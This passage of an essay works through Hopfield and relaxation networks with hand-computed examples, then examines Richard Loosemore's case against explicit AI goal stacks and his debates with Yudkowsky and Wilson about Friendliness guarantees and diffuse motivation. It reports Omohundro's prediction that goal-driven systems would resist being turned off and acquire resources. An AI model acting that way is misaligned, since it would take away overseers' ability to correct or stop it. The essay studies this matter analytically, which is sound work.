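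$$a_i - \theta_i\,(a_i - r_i) + n_i\,(M - a_i).$$

The middle term pulls the node back towards its resting level $r_i$, which is higher for common words. The last term pushes the node up, but more weakly as the node nears the maximum $M$. When the net input is negative, a matching term pushes the node down towards a minimum. With a resting level of 0, a decay rate $\theta$ of 0.1, a maximum of 1 and a steady input of 0.2, the activation levels off at two thirds, where the pull and the push are equal. Doubling the input raises that level only to 0.8.

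When someone sees WORK, the four letter nodes excite *work*. The node for *word* receives support from three letters but inhibition from the *k* and from *work*, so it ends up less active than *work*. The *work* node also sends activation back to its letters, which makes the *k* more active than it would be on its own. MAVE has no word node, but *have*, *gave*, *save* and *move* each share three letters with it and strengthen those letters. The model therefore behaves as if it had rules about which strings are pronounceable, though McClelland and Rumelhart gave it none. Princeton University's *Language Processing* course slides describe letter perception in the model as constraint satisfaction through a settling process.

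In the second part of the work, Rumelhart and McClelland reported that computer simulations of a number of experiments had reproduced the basic facts of word perception. But McClelland later acknowledged that the model failed on some aspects of the data that earlier models and simple Bayesian considerations captured easily. This matters for Loosemore, who opposed Bayesian designs, because it shows that a network of weak constraints can explain an ability well without doing better than a probabilistic account.

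The model also fits his views on method less well than one might expect. McClelland and Rumelhart started from the behaviour they wanted to explain, decided what each node would stand for, and chose which nodes would excite which, so they designed the model top-down, though only for a narrow ability. A network that learns its own connections would avoid top-down design but might still use rules. *Questioning Foundations* describes a network that learned to judge logical arguments. Its builders took this as a sign that such reasoning need not use rules, though they did not examine the network's structure. When other researchers examined a different network trained on the same problem, they found standard rules of logic in it.

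### Two interpretations of one drawing

A network of four units is small enough to work through by hand. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0). The example is a drawing that someone can see as a duck or as a rabbit. Unit A stands for a beak, B for a duck, C for a pair of ears and D for a rabbit.

The links A–B and C–D have strength +1, because beaks go with ducks and ears with rabbits. All other pairs have strength −1. Each unit also has a bias, a fixed push towards on or off: 0.6 for A, −0.2 for B, 0.5 for C and −0.3 for D. So the lines of the drawing support both the beak and the ears, but each animal needs support from other units to turn on.

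The energy of a state measures how badly it fits the links and biases. It has nothing to do with electricity or heat. If $s_i$ is the state of unit $i$, $b_i$ its bias and $w_{ij}$ the strength of the link between $i$ and $j$, then

$$E = -\sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j - \sum_i b_i s_i,$$

with each pair counted once. Suppose the network starts with A and C on. Their link adds 1 to the energy and their biases take away 1.1, so $E = -0.1$.

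The network now checks one unit at a time. It adds up the strengths of the unit's links to other units that are on, adds the bias, and turns the unit on if the total is above zero and off otherwise. If it checks A, B, C and D in that order, this happens:

| Unit | Input plus bias | Result | Units on | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 + 0.6 = −0.4 | turns off | C | −0.5 |
| B | −1 − 0.2 = −1.2 | stays off | C | −0.5 |
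| C | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | stays on | C | −0.5 |
| D | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | turns on | C, D | −1.2 |

Another round changes nothing, and the network has settled on the rabbit. From the same start, the order C, D, A, B leads to the duck:

| Unit | Input plus bias | Result | Units on | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | turns off | A | −0.6 |
| D | −1 − 0.3 = −1.3 | stays off | A | −0.6 |
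| A | 0 + 0.6 = 0.6 | stays on | A | −0.6 |
| B | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | turns on | A, B | −1.4 |

The two interpretations compete through the links, and no part of the network compares ducks with rabbits. Each outcome violates some of the constraints. In the rabbit state, A is off although it has the largest bias of the four. In the duck state, B is on although its bias is against it.

Both outcomes are attractors. If something switches D off in the rabbit state, D comes back on at its next check, whatever order the network follows. The duck has the lowest energy of the 16 possible states, while the rabbit is only a local minimum, a state whose energy no change to a single unit can lower. Even the easiest path from the rabbit to the duck passes back through the starting state, at −0.1, so the network's energy would first have to rise by 1.1, which the rule never allows.

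The final state therefore depends on whether the network checks A or C first. The one it checks first turns off, and its partner never comes on. If the order is random, the network ends in the worse state half the time.

### Why the energy never rises

The physicist John Hopfield proved that networks of this kind must settle. In Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, each unit checks its input at random moments, and the link from $i$ to $j$ has the same strength as the link from $j$ to $i$. If unit $i$ changes by $\Delta s_i$ while the others stay as they are, the energy changes by

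$$\Delta E = -\,\Delta s_i \Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j + b_i\Big).$$

The quantity in brackets is the total that determines the unit's next state. If it is positive, the unit can only turn on or stay on, so $\Delta s_i$ is 1 or 0 and the energy falls or stays the same. If it is negative, the unit can only turn off or stay off, so $\Delta s_i$ is −1 or 0 and the energy again falls or stays the same.

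A network of $N$ units has $2^N$ states, so its energy can fall only a finite number of times. When a unit's total input is exactly zero, turning it off leaves the energy unchanged, but the network can do this only until it runs out of units to turn off. It therefore eventually reaches a state in which checking any unit changes nothing. Hopfield mostly set the biases to zero, which does not affect the argument.

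This derivation obtains the behaviour of the whole network from a local rule, and it holds for any number of units and any symmetric links. It guarantees only a local minimum, and in the example both the rabbit and the duck meet that condition.

Hopfield also worked in the opposite direction, first choosing which states should be stable and then calculating links to make them so. He wanted a memory that could recover a whole item from part of it, such as a full journal reference from "& Wannier, (1941)". He set the link between each pair of units to the number of stored states in which the two match minus the number in which they differ. If a few units in a stored state are wrong, the links usually correct them.

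Hopfield estimated how many states a network can store before recall becomes unreliable. When a network of 100 units stores ten random states, the state it is recalling pushes each unit in the right direction with a strength of about 50. The other nine interfere at random, with a typical strength of $\sqrt{9 \times 50}$, or about 21. This interference is strong enough to flip a given unit about 0.9% of the time, so all 100 units should be right in about 40% of cases, though in simulations the figure was 60%. Recall becomes seriously unreliable once the number of stored states passes about 15% of the number of units.

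Hopfield also started a 30-unit network with five stored states from random positions. About 85% of the trials ended in one of the stored states or its mirror image, with every unit reversed, which the method also stores. Another 5% ended very close to a stored state, and 10% ended in stable states of no obvious meaning.

Hopfield's network partly answers Loosemore's inverse question. Hopfield specified a global property, derived local links that would produce it, and predicted roughly when they would fail. Conway could not have done that for the patterns of the Game of Life. Loosemore could reply that a list of stored patterns is far from intelligent behaviour, and that even this network acquired stable states Hopfield had not chosen. Still, the main properties of the best-understood example of relaxation were derived, which is awkward for his argument.

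### Outside the conditions of the proof

Hopfield's result holds for fixed, symmetric links and simple units that change one at a time. Loosemore's swarm would differ in several ways, each of which affects the guarantee.

Loosemore calls the process parallel, but units that all update at the same time may never settle. Suppose the four-unit network starts with A and C on and updates every unit at once. All four totals are negative, so every unit turns off and the energy rises from −0.1 to 0. At the next update, A and C have only their positive biases, so both turn on again, and the network alternates between these two states forever. Hopfield avoided this by having units update at random times without a common clock, which he also thought was more realistic for a brain. Loosemore can do the same if his parallel process doesn't require units to update simultaneously.

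Asymmetric links can keep a network from settling even when units update one at a time. Suppose A excites B with a strength of 1 while B inhibits A with a strength of 1, and the biases are 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If both units are off at first, A turns on, which turns B on, which turns A off, which turns B off, and the cycle repeats. No energy function of the kind above exists for this pair, because a single number for the link cannot describe both A's effect on B and B's effect on A.

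Hopfield tested how much this matters by giving 30 units random links, with the strength in one direction independent of the strength in the other. The most common outcome was still a stable state, usually reached after each unit had had about four chances to change. In 50 trials with one such set of links, every run ended in one of two or three ways. Occasionally the network alternated between a few states, or wandered unpredictably near one of them, visiting the equivalent of about 25 states out of roughly a billion.

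The proof therefore fails when the links are asymmetric, but the system may still settle. Hopfield explained that each change in energy then has two parts. One always lowers the energy, and the other is as likely to raise it as to lower it, like the random motion of molecules in a warm object. His explanation assumes that the links are random. Links that a machine has learned, or that encode which things follow from others, would not be random, and their effects might not cancel out.

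Learning can keep the links symmetric. Under the rule that Hopfield borrowed from the psychologist Donald Hebb, a link changes according to how often its two units are active together, which is the same in both directions. If links change slowly, the network can settle before they change much. But each change alters the energies of the states, so existing attractors may disappear. Hopfield found that adding memories beyond the network's capacity makes all memories irretrievable unless something removes old ones. One way to remove them is to limit the strength of each link, which leaves the network with only its recent memories. Loosemore's machine would learn throughout its lifetime, so it would have to deal with this loss of memories.

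Units with internal machinery are a larger departure. Suppose that a unit tires after a long time on, and its bias drops by 2 until it has rested. If the network starts with the duck, A's total falls to 1 + 0.6 − 2 = −0.4 when A tires, and A turns off. B loses A's support and also turns off, then C turns on and brings on D. Later C tires, and the duck returns. People who stare at an ambiguous drawing report a similar alternation. The network now has no permanent resting state, which may be an advantage, since a mind that settled permanently would have stopped thinking. But Hopfield's theorem does not apply to this network, because the energy of the four on-off states leaves out how tired each unit is.

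*Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties like those of two-state neurons* (Hopfield, 1984) extended the convergence result from on-off units to units whose output varies continuously, as it does in the reading model. But there is no general reason to expect convergence when the units have arbitrary machinery inside them.

### Molecules in working memory

Loosemore described his own version most fully in two papers on consciousness. *Consciousness in Human and Machine* (Loosemore, 2008) calls it the "molecular framework", and *Human and Machine Consciousness as a Boundary Effect in the Concept Analysis Mechanism* (Loosemore, 2012) repeats the account with small changes. The background is the system's long-term memory, which holds one "element" for each concept, such as *chair* or *sitting*. The foreground, roughly its working memory, holds "atoms", which are instances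 of the concepts currently in use. Someone thinking about three chairs has three *chair* atoms in the foreground and one *chair* element in the background.

Atoms link into clusters that represent what the system sees, hears or is thinking about. The atoms are active, so processes within and between them make most of the changes to the clusters. A *cat* atom linked to one for a crouching posture will tend to activate *pounce*. Signals from the senses arrive at the edge of the foreground and activate atoms for simple features, while more abstract concepts lie nearer the centre. A large cluster near the centre represents the system itself, and close to it is a part that can start actions, which Loosemore calls the "Make It So" place.

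In his 2011 post, Loosemore described the same process as relaxation. Simple agents continually adjust to their neighbours and join into larger "molecules", the structures that working memory holds. Some agents have their states fixed from outside. Those connected to the retina, for example, respond to light regardless of their neighbours, so they act as seeds around which molecules grow. The motivation system, made up of many scattered agents, is another source of seeds. It gives the thinking system its wants and constrains how the thinking system satisfies them. The molecules change constantly and never become completely stable, but the agents always move "downhill" towards more stable states.

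The four-unit network shows how an anchor of this kind can work. Suppose the network has settled on the rabbit, and then a clearer view of the beak holds A on. The energy rises to 0.2. D now has a total of −1 + 1 − 0.3 = −0.3 and turns off. Without D, C turns off too, and B comes on. The network ends with the duck whatever order the units update in, although only A was held on from outside. Hopfield suggested using his memory network in this way, holding the known parts of an item fixed while the rest adjust.

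Motivation would presumably act more often as a push than as a clamp. If a motivational agent adds 0.3 to the bias of C, the rabbit has the lowest energy of any state, −1.5. But if the network starts with A and C on and checks C first, C's total is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2, so C turns off and the network still settles on the duck. With a push of 0.6, it settles on the rabbit whatever the checking order. A weak motive can therefore make an outcome the best available without bringing it about, if the push is too small to overcome the links that oppose it.

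### What Loosemore left open

Loosemore's accounts of the framework give no link strengths, no rule for updating an atom and no measure that "downhill" could refer to. He did not say what an atom's internal machinery consists of, although that machinery is what most distinguishes his proposal from Hopfield's. He also left open how the system acquires its constraints and how the "Make It So" place determines that a molecule is stable enough to act on.

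One of the harder gaps to fill is how to compare states. Hopfield's network has a fixed set of units, so it is clear what it means for one state to have less energy than another, but Loosemore's atoms come and go. If a foreground with 40 atoms turns into one with 55, someone has to decide how to compare them before calling the change downhill. McClelland and Rumelhart avoided the problem by giving each letter a separate node for each position in the word, which is practical for four positions but not for every possible arrangement of chairs in a room.

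Loosemore also relied on "operators" to change the clusters. Some create a concept from a new combination of known ones, some bring in more detail, and some build analogies. In 2008 he wrote that an active design would have no external mechanisms that manipulate atoms, but by 2012 he had changed this to "few, if any". The operators' functions are a large part of what makes thought general, and simple relaxation does not provide them. It can only select among interpretations that the network already has units for, so a network with units only for ducks and rabbits will never settle on a hare.

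In both papers on consciousness, Loosemore said that his argument did not depend on the specifics of the framework and that other AGI designs could be translated into it. This generality helps a theory of consciousness, but it makes the framework a weak alternative to explicit goals, because a design with a goal stack could be translated into it too.

The design he called "Swarm Relaxation Intelligence" in 2014 is more restrictive. Its individual atoms often have no clear meaning. It makes no explicit calculations of truth or utility, or none that are pivotal. Its motivation works by the same distributed relaxation as its thinking. This description rules out a conventional goal stack but still doesn't specify what a programmer should write.

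None of these descriptions includes a program or simulation results. In the 2014 paper, Loosemore compared the two kinds of design by counting how many systems of each work at about the human level. He counted no logical systems and "approximately seven billion" swarm relaxation systems, meaning the human population. Both counts would have been zero if he had included only machines. The figure of seven billion assumes that people think by relaxation, which the reading model supports for one narrow skill.

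## From complexity to the rejection of designed goals

Even if people do think by relaxation, it does not follow that a complex machine could not be governed by a written goal. The abstract of the 2007 chapter draws no conclusion about goals. Loosemore wrote most of what is needed to connect the two subjects, but in scattered posts over several years, and he never assembled it into one argument. A reconstruction could go like this:

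1. A stated goal such as "be benevolent" has content only through the concepts of the system that holds it.
2. A complex AGI learns those concepts for itself, so its designer does not fix their content.
3. So a goal stack cannot guarantee what an abstract goal will come to mean, or which subgoals the machine will derive from it.
4. So motivation should use the same distributed constraints as thought.

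Loosemore asserted something close to the third step and wanted the design described in the fourth. The first two steps are reconstructions that apply his claims about knowledge to goals. The inferences marked by "so" at the start of two steps are also reconstructions.

### What Loosemore wrote about each step

One source of the first step is the exchange behind the September 2005 post. Loosemore complained there that Bayesian designers overlooked the mechanism that connects a system's internal symbols to things in the world. He thought that in their kind of system this mechanism would need more intelligence than the reasoning engine, and that the designers did not notice because they supplied the missing intelligence by defining the symbols themselves. Yudkowsky agreed that this had often happened, but thought Bayesian theory could readily explain the mechanism.

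Loosemore made this point about knowledge, but it also applies to goals. If a programmer types "benevolent" into a goal statement, the word has no effect until some part of the machine can distinguish benevolent acts from others.

The second step starts from Loosemore's premise that complexity would arise mainly where a system forms its concepts. The reconstruction adds that the designer therefore loses control of what the concepts contain, but this inference is less certain. A process can have a reliable result even if nobody can work it out in advance. For example, nobody can derive the process by which children learn the concept *dog*, yet nearly all of them end up with the same concept as their neighbours.

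The clearest source for the third step is a later argument on the AGI list about Omohundro (2008). In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro predicted that the nature of goal-driven systems would lead even a chess-playing robot to resist being turned off and try to acquire resources, unless its designers took special care. Loosemore objected that Omohundro was assuming a goal stack. In such a system, "Improve Thyself" would be an explicit statement, but so vague that the machine could interpret it in infinitely many ways, making the machine's behaviour "completely indeterminate". Loosemore accepted that a goal stack more or less works for a goal like putting a red pyramid on a green block. But he complained that everyone expected the method to scale up to vague goals, although nobody had tried it in a general intelligence.

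Ambiguity multiplies as a machine breaks a goal down. If each of ten successive decisions allows three reasonable readings, the machine has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ defensible ways to carry out the original goal. However, many of these may lead to much the same result, and a machine that understands the situation could reject most of the others.

Another subscriber replied that "Improve Thyself" was indeterminate only because it gave no standard of success. He suggested a longer version, in which the machine becomes better at achieving whatever goals people specify later. This is an improvement because people can measure performance on a range of tasks. "Be benevolent" is harder to repair in this way, because a definition of benevolence will use words such as "harm" and "consent", which the machine must also interpret.

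Loosemore objects here to vague language, and his objection would apply equally to a machine that was not complex. Others reached similar conclusions without relying on complexity. Wang argues in *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* that a general-purpose system has to deal with problems for which its knowledge and resources are insufficient, so its actions may have results nobody anticipated. The goal that actually guides an action may also be inconsistent with the goals people gave the system. Wang used this argument against Yudkowsky's hope that an AI's goals could remain knowably stable, but Yudkowsky's own example of the smiling faces also describes a learned concept whose content its designers did not choose. The third step is therefore more secure than the complex systems problem, and someone can accept it while rejecting everything Loosemore said about complexity.

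### Epicycles and aircraft

In 2005 the participants agreed that a goal system might go wrong in this way but disagreed about whether anyone could rule it out. Yudkowsky based his confidence on Bayesian probability and expected utility. He bet that he could describe how AIXI, given infinite computing power, would handle any three subtleties of real intelligence that Loosemore named.

Loosemore compared this to the reasoning of Ptolemy's followers, who explained the planets' movements by epicycles, circles whose centres move around other circles. Challenged to name something epicycles could not explain, they too could have promised to add more. An epicycle model can fit very well. Suppose a point moves around an ellipse that extends 5 units from its centre along one axis and 3 along the other. In complex numbers, its position is

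$$5\cos t + 3i\sin t = 4e^{it} + e^{-it}.$$

The right-hand side describes a circle of radius 4 carrying a circle of radius 1 that turns the other way. The radii add to 5 along the long axis and subtract to 3 along the short one. These two circles trace the ellipse exactly, and further circles can reproduce a planet's changes of speed, but no such circles move the planet. Loosemore thought Bayesian theorists had made the same mistake of taking a formalism that describes a system for the mechanism inside it.

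Yudkowsky answered that ellipses are better than epicycles because they are simpler. Even if astronomers lacked the computing power to calculate elliptical orbits and had to approximate them with epicycles, they would still need to know about the ellipses to choose good approximations. He thought exact probability theory was related to practical methods of reasoning in the same way.

Loosemore replied the next day that his attack was "at the paradigm level" and did not depend on any particular situation that an infinitely large Bayesian computer could not handle. He quoted an astronomy textbook's account of Copernicus, whose model still used circles, at least as many as the older models. No observation favoured Copernicus's theory over Ptolemy's, so Copernicus appealed to its simplicity and elegance. Loosemore said he was doing something similar. But Copernicus had published a rival model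 that astronomers could compare with Ptolemy's, while Loosemore refused to discuss his alternatives until people understood his criticism.

Loosemore's criticism also missed what Yudkowsky had said about expected utility. In the message Loosemore was answering, Yudkowsky wrote that the "enlightened" use Bayesian inference and expected utility to *measure* the power of an intelligence. He compared this to knowing how to measure aerodynamic lift, which is different from knowing how to build an aeroplane but greatly helps anyone who tries.

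The two also argued about Carnot engines, the ideal engines that set an upper limit on how efficiently heat can do work. With a boiler at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300, the limit is $1 - 300/600$, or 50%. An engineer can use this figure to judge a steam engine that works differently from Carnot's ideal. Loosemore called the analogy false because Carnot engines belong to the part of thermodynamics that is not complex. This objection may limit how far anyone can apply such a theory to minds, but it does not show that the theory is a design to copy rather than a standard for judging designs.

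Yudkowsky also asked what complexity theory predicts, and Loosemore objected to his demand for "one good, solid, predictive equation" about cognitive systems. The objection was reasonable, because a claim that some method will fail can be true without an equation. But the Carnot limit also rules out certain designs, and engineers can use it to work out which ones will fail and by how much. Loosemore's claim gave designers no comparable way to tell whether their own system was complex enough to be affected.

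### Wilson's narrower guarantee

In September 2005, Loosemore drew the corollary that absolute guarantees of Friendliness are impossible if working AGIs are complex. Two weeks later, Wilson described a much narrower guarantee, that whatever the AI was optimising for would stay within certain bounds. He did not want to predict its particular actions or thoughts, and he agreed that predicting much more than its targets would be impossible. Within those bounds, he was happy to allow all kinds of complexity. The machine would be complex in some respects and not in others, as he thought many existing technologies were.

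Complexity in part of a system does not rule out every guarantee about the whole, so Loosemore's corollary is too broad as he stated it. Bank transfers are a counterexample. Thousands of customers send each other money for reasons that nobody can foresee, so nobody can predict tomorrow's balances. But if the software always subtracts from one account exactly what it adds to another, these transfers can never change the total of all balances. A programmer can prove this by examining a single transfer, without modelling the customers.

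The first two steps of the reconstruction provide a better objection to Wilson. The total in a bank is a sum of stored numbers, whereas a machine's target depends on what its concepts refer to. Even if a proof shows that the statement "protect people" will survive every redesign unchanged, the machine's target can still change if its concept of a person changes as it learns. Wilson would also have to prove that the concept stays within bounds, and Loosemore expected the complexity to arise in concept formation.

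Wilson hoped to overcome this difficulty by making the whole system "causally clean" and Bayesian from the ground up, though not necessarily driven by expected utility. Rational components in a rational framework would form a rational system, and restrictions on how they interact would prevent unwanted effects. He thought such an AGI was probably possible with unlimited computing power. The critical question was whether a practical one existed, and he knew of nobody else working on it. He said his optimism was only a personal opinion.

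The comparison with epicycles applies better to this plan than to Yudkowsky's remark about aeroplanes, because Wilson wanted the formalism to be the mechanism at every level. Loosemore had called a system with the same character at both levels a freak, and Wilson was proposing to build one deliberately. This was consistent, because such systems can exist and an engineer needs to build only one. Wilson also accepted that people might build an AGI by "emergence", with enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, but he thought it would very probably be hostile to human goals.

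In October, Loosemore rejected the demand for proof altogether, writing that "Proofs are for mathematicians" (quoted in Wilson's reply). He compared the demand to asking for a proof that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. People can be confident that no such tree will evolve, although nobody could prove it, so a claim isn't doubtful just because it is unproven. But nobody designed trees to make proofs about them easy, and an engineer can choose a design that makes proofs easier. Wilson was making this point when he remarked that verifiable AGIs would resemble software more than organisms.

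Loosemore protested that he had said nothing of the kind, and Wilson answered that Loosemore's assertion implied it. Loosemore also called the Institute's work on Friendly AI "armchair speculation". Wilson admitted he had no workable theory but compared the work to theoretical physics, where a mature theory follows years of work on its precursors. Wilson had no verifiable design, but Loosemore had not proved that one was impossible, and neither man could show that the other's project would fail.

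### From modules to diffuse motivation

If nobody can guarantee what a written goal will mean, a designer might try to do without one. Diffuse motivation comes from many weak constraints spread through the system instead of from stated goals. Loosemore came closest to using this term in 2011, when he described the motivation system as "a diffuse collection of agents".

A care-home robot, for example, might have to decide whether to enter a resident's room. The sound of crying adds 0.6 in favour of entering, and the fact that her medicine is due adds 0.4. Her closed door subtracts 0.3, and her request an hour ago to be left alone subtracts 0.5. The total is 0.2, so the robot goes in. If no medicine is due, the total is −0.2 and it stays outside. The robot contains no statement such as "comfort the residents" or "respect their privacy", though an observer might use those phrases to summarise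 what it does. In a full relaxation system, each of these influences would depend on many others, and they would not all feed into a single decision.

In an August 2005 post, before he rejected designed goals, Loosemore placed separate motivation modules beneath the intelligence. The default module was curiosity, without which an AI "just lies in the crib and dribbles", and the AI could later build others, such as compassion. He gave his own anger as an example of a module, saying that he sometimes shouted at his son under stress, regretted it, and would have switched the module off for good if he could. Someone could install or remove each of these motives, and complexity plays no part in the post.

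The October proposal separates motivation from "the immediate goal stack", which implies that the machine would still have one, so at that point Loosemore did not reject explicit goals completely. He wanted to put different motivational systems into small artificial minds and let them interact in simple virtual worlds. Researchers would study the minds' stability, cooperation and reactions to threats, and might even monitor their thoughts for signs of breakdown. He was replacing proof with experiment, as he had in his argument about method. Wilson thought the experiments reasonable in themselves but "ridiculously unsafe and overoptimistic" given the dangers.

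In 2011, Loosemore still wrote that human motivation includes some altruistic modules and some selfish or aggressive ones, and that an AGI's builders could leave out the unwanted ones. This does not fit easily with a diffuse system. If a builder can identify aggression as a module and omit it, she is still choosing motives from a list, even if each motive is diffuse internally. But if aggression depends on constraints scattered through the whole system, she may not be able to remove it without changing much else.

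### The contrast of 2014

By 2014, Loosemore expected motivation to use the same mechanism as thought. He contrasted two classes of design, which differ in more than their goals:

| Feature | Canonical Logical AI | Swarm Relaxation Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic elements | Atoms that stand for things in the world | Atoms that may stand for things, but may well have no clear meaning individually |
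| Inside the elements | No active machinery that makes combinations unpredictable | Probably active machinery, which affects how combinations behave |
| How elements combine | Logical rules join atoms into statements with degrees of truth | Atoms change state to satisfy weak constraints between them |
| What moves thinking forward | Functions that preserve truth | Relaxation in parallel, with no pivotal calculation of truth or utility |
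| Motivation | Goal statements, machinery for finding subgoals, and an expected utility function | Constraints spread through the system, as in thinking |
| Where a faulty motive can come from | Possibly a single statement | Less often a single place, because much of the context also counts |

The conditions for a logical AI apply only to its core. Loosemore allowed it a neural network for vision, for example.

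The 2014 paper does not mention complex systems. But under the second row of the table, a logical AI must not contain elements whose combinations depend unpredictably on their internal machinery, which is nearly the same as requiring that it not be complex. Loosemore therefore defined his two classes partly by complexity, the subject of the 2007 chapter. He used it only to sort the designs, and did not argue from it that stated goals would fail.

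Loosemore objected that supporters of logical AIs give them what he called a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". Such a machine would know that abstract terms have unclear boundaries, that probabilities contain errors, and that it must sometimes stop a search before finding the best answer. It would also know that new information can overturn its beliefs and that engineers may revise its reasoning methods. Loosemore thought no coherent intelligence could know all this and still carry out a plan its programmers called a mistake.

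This argument works only against a machine that misjudges the facts. A machine can know exactly what its programmers intended and still have a utility function that gives their intentions no weight. Its reasoning then contains no error, because its utility function ranks outcomes rather than describing what the programmers meant.

Loosemore supported the contrast by pointing out that there were no working logical AGIs, but seven billion people. The lack of working examples is a fair objection to any claim that logical AGIs would inevitably behave in a particular way. But it applies equally to his own prediction that such a machine would notice the contradiction in its design and turn itself into a swarm relaxation system. In another version of the paper, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore predicted only that the machine would make itself less unstable and "(probably)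 safer".

The seven billion human minds are variations on one design, produced by one evolutionary history. They show that this design can support general intelligence, but they provide little evidence about other relaxation systems. They are also poor evidence that the design's motives are safe, since Loosemore himself said in 2011 that humans are not safe. The two classes do not cover every possible design. Large trained networks are not logical AIs, because few of their elements have a clear meaning, but most of them compute their outputs in a fixed sequence of steps and do not settle by relaxation.

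### A utility function that nobody wrote

The 2014 contrast depends partly on whether a system calculates utilities. But a utility function can describe a system's choices even if nothing inside the system represents it. For example, if we define the utility of the four-unit network that settles on a duck or a rabbit as its negative energy, the duck has a utility of 1.4, the rabbit 1.2 and the starting state 0.1. Every change of state raises the utility, although each unit responds only to its own links and bias.

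The subscriber who defended Omohundro on the AGI list claimed that every system of urges and constraints has a utility function exactly equivalent to their weighted sum. This is true of the four-unit network because its links are symmetric, but it fails for the asymmetric pair of units that cycles forever, since no quantity can keep rising around a cycle. Even where the function exists, the system may not maximise it. An agent choosing the highest utility would always pick the duck, while the network with a random checking order ends with the rabbit half the time.

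Economists can find a utility function from an agent's choices alone. Suppose the care robot ranks a calm resident best, a distressed resident worst, and a resident left alone in between. Let calm have a utility of 1 and distress a utility of 0. If the robot is indifferent between leaving her alone for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of calm and a 30% chance of distress, leaving her alone has a utility of 0.7.

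We can use this number to predict a new choice. An 80% chance of leaving her alone, with distress otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A 60% chance of calm, with distress otherwise, has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 = 0.60, so the robot should prefer it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for any agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, whether or not the agent stores the numbers anywhere.

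One condition is that preferences must not run in a circle. If a robot prefers calm to solitude, solitude to conversation and conversation to calm, no assignment of utilities can match its preferences. Sensitivity to context, which Loosemore counted as an advantage of relaxation systems, can produce circles like this. An observer can sometimes remove them by treating solitude in the morning and solitude at night as different outcomes. But if she divides outcomes finely enough, she can describe any behaviour by giving a utility of 1 to whatever the robot did and 0 to everything else. Such a function predicts nothing, and Loosemore's complaint about endless epicycles applies to it.

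A program can also contain a utility function that describes its behaviour badly, perhaps because the program runs out of time before comparing its options or has mistaken beliefs about their results. So knowing that a machine has an explicit utility function is not enough to predict what it will do. Theories of utility may still be relevant to a machine that has none. If a diffuse system makes consistent choices and can foresee their effects, Omohundro's reasons for expecting it to acquire resources may apply, depending on what it prefers.

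Omohundro also expected self-improving systems to represent their goals explicitly as utility functions, whereas Loosemore expected an explicit system to redesign itself as a swarm. Neither had an AGI to examine, so both were guessing what a machine would do if it could redesign itself.

### Written plans and designed constraints

The simplest reason to doubt the last step of the reconstruction is that people can follow written plans. According to Loosemore, the human mind is at least partly complex and works by weak constraints. Yet surgeons go through checklists, and people spend years working towards qualifications they chose in advance. A complex mind can therefore act on an explicit goal and break it into subgoals, much as a goal stack does.

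Loosemore could reply that a written plan works because of the motives and common sense of the person who follows it. Someone with "milk" on a shopping list does not buy a tanker of it, and will set the list aside if another customer collapses. This is a good reply, but it supports adding explicit goals to more diffuse motives, not leaving explicit goals out. He apparently proposed something like this in October 2005. Nicholas Wilson, Helie and Sun describe a similar combination in *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*. CLARION, their computer model of the mind, has both drives and an explicit goal structure, which can be a list or a stack.

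A more serious difficulty is that the third step also counts against constraints a designer chooses. In the care robot, one constraint connects crying with entering the room. Its effect depends on what the robot has learned to recognise as crying. If that concept includes loud laughter, the robot will intrude on people who are enjoying themselves, even if the designer set the constraint's strength correctly. Replacing one statement about benevolence with a thousand weak constraints gives the designer more concepts to worry about. She could let the robot learn the constraints from examples, but she could use the same examples to teach it what "benevolent" means.

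Loosemore suggested a way around this in a forum exchange about the 2014 paper. He argued that a machine's concepts and a human's will converge if both use very large numbers of weak constraints. When someone asked whether an AI might consider psychological manipulation acceptable because it was not physical force, he answered that the AI would connect manipulation with deception, deception with harm, and harm with unfriendliness, so nobody would have to remember to list manipulation as a special case.

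If he is right about this, the difficulty with designed constraints largely disappears, but so does the second step of the argument. A machine whose learned concepts reliably match human ones would also understand "be benevolent" correctly, and its designer could write that down as a goal. To prefer diffuse motivation on these grounds, Loosemore needs concepts that are too unreliable for one written goal but reliable enough for thousands of constraints. This is possible if the other constraints can override a few that rest on bad concepts, as long as most of the concepts are not wrong in the same way. But that advantage would come from having many partly independent constraints, and a designer could build those into a system that was not complex.

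## Whether diffuse motivation would stay stable

A thousand weak constraints are safer than one written goal only if most of them do not fail at the same time. Loosemore was sure they would not. From 2011 he also argued that a machine with diffuse motivation would keep its original motives, however much it learned or rebuilt itself.

In his February 2011 post, Loosemore wrote that a very large number of mutually reinforcing constraints would keep such a machine's motives stable. If it began with broad empathy for people, it could not adopt a bizarre new motive, because that would break too many constraints at once. It would always be "settling back toward a large global attractor". As it learned, it would develop only ideas that fitted its wish to help. If it redesigned itself, it would want the new motivation system to match the old one, so its motives would not drift. He also thought a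 cosmic ray striking the motivation module was about as likely to produce violent motives as a cosmic ray was to give a person a working third arm.

In his 2014 paper, Loosemore identified the weakness he wanted to avoid as a single point of failure, a part whose fault is enough to bring down the whole system. The statement at the bottom of a goal stack is such a part. In 2015 he posted a longer version of the paper on LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky founded for discussing rationality and AI. There he acknowledged that nobody had built an AGI of the swarm type, but predicted that such systems would be "inherently stable in a way that is barely understood today".

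In the discussion that followed, he compared constraints to the molecules of a gas. An ordinary office holds about $10^{27}$ air molecules, so a million of them supply about one part in $10^{21}$ of the pressure on its walls, and what those million do hardly matters. He thought a few bad constraints would have just as little effect on a concept, so a machine's concept of harm could not match the human one in every familiar case and then differ disastrously in some unusual one.

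### Independent errors and shared ones

The averaging argument is sound if the errors are independent. Suppose a motive depends on 25 constraints, each wrong with probability 0.2, and the machine behaves badly when a majority of them are wrong. The probability of that is

$$\sum_{k=13}^{25} \binom{25}{k}\, 0.2^{k}\, 0.8^{25-k} \approx 0.0004.$$

A machine that relied on only one of these constraints would behave badly about 500 times as often.

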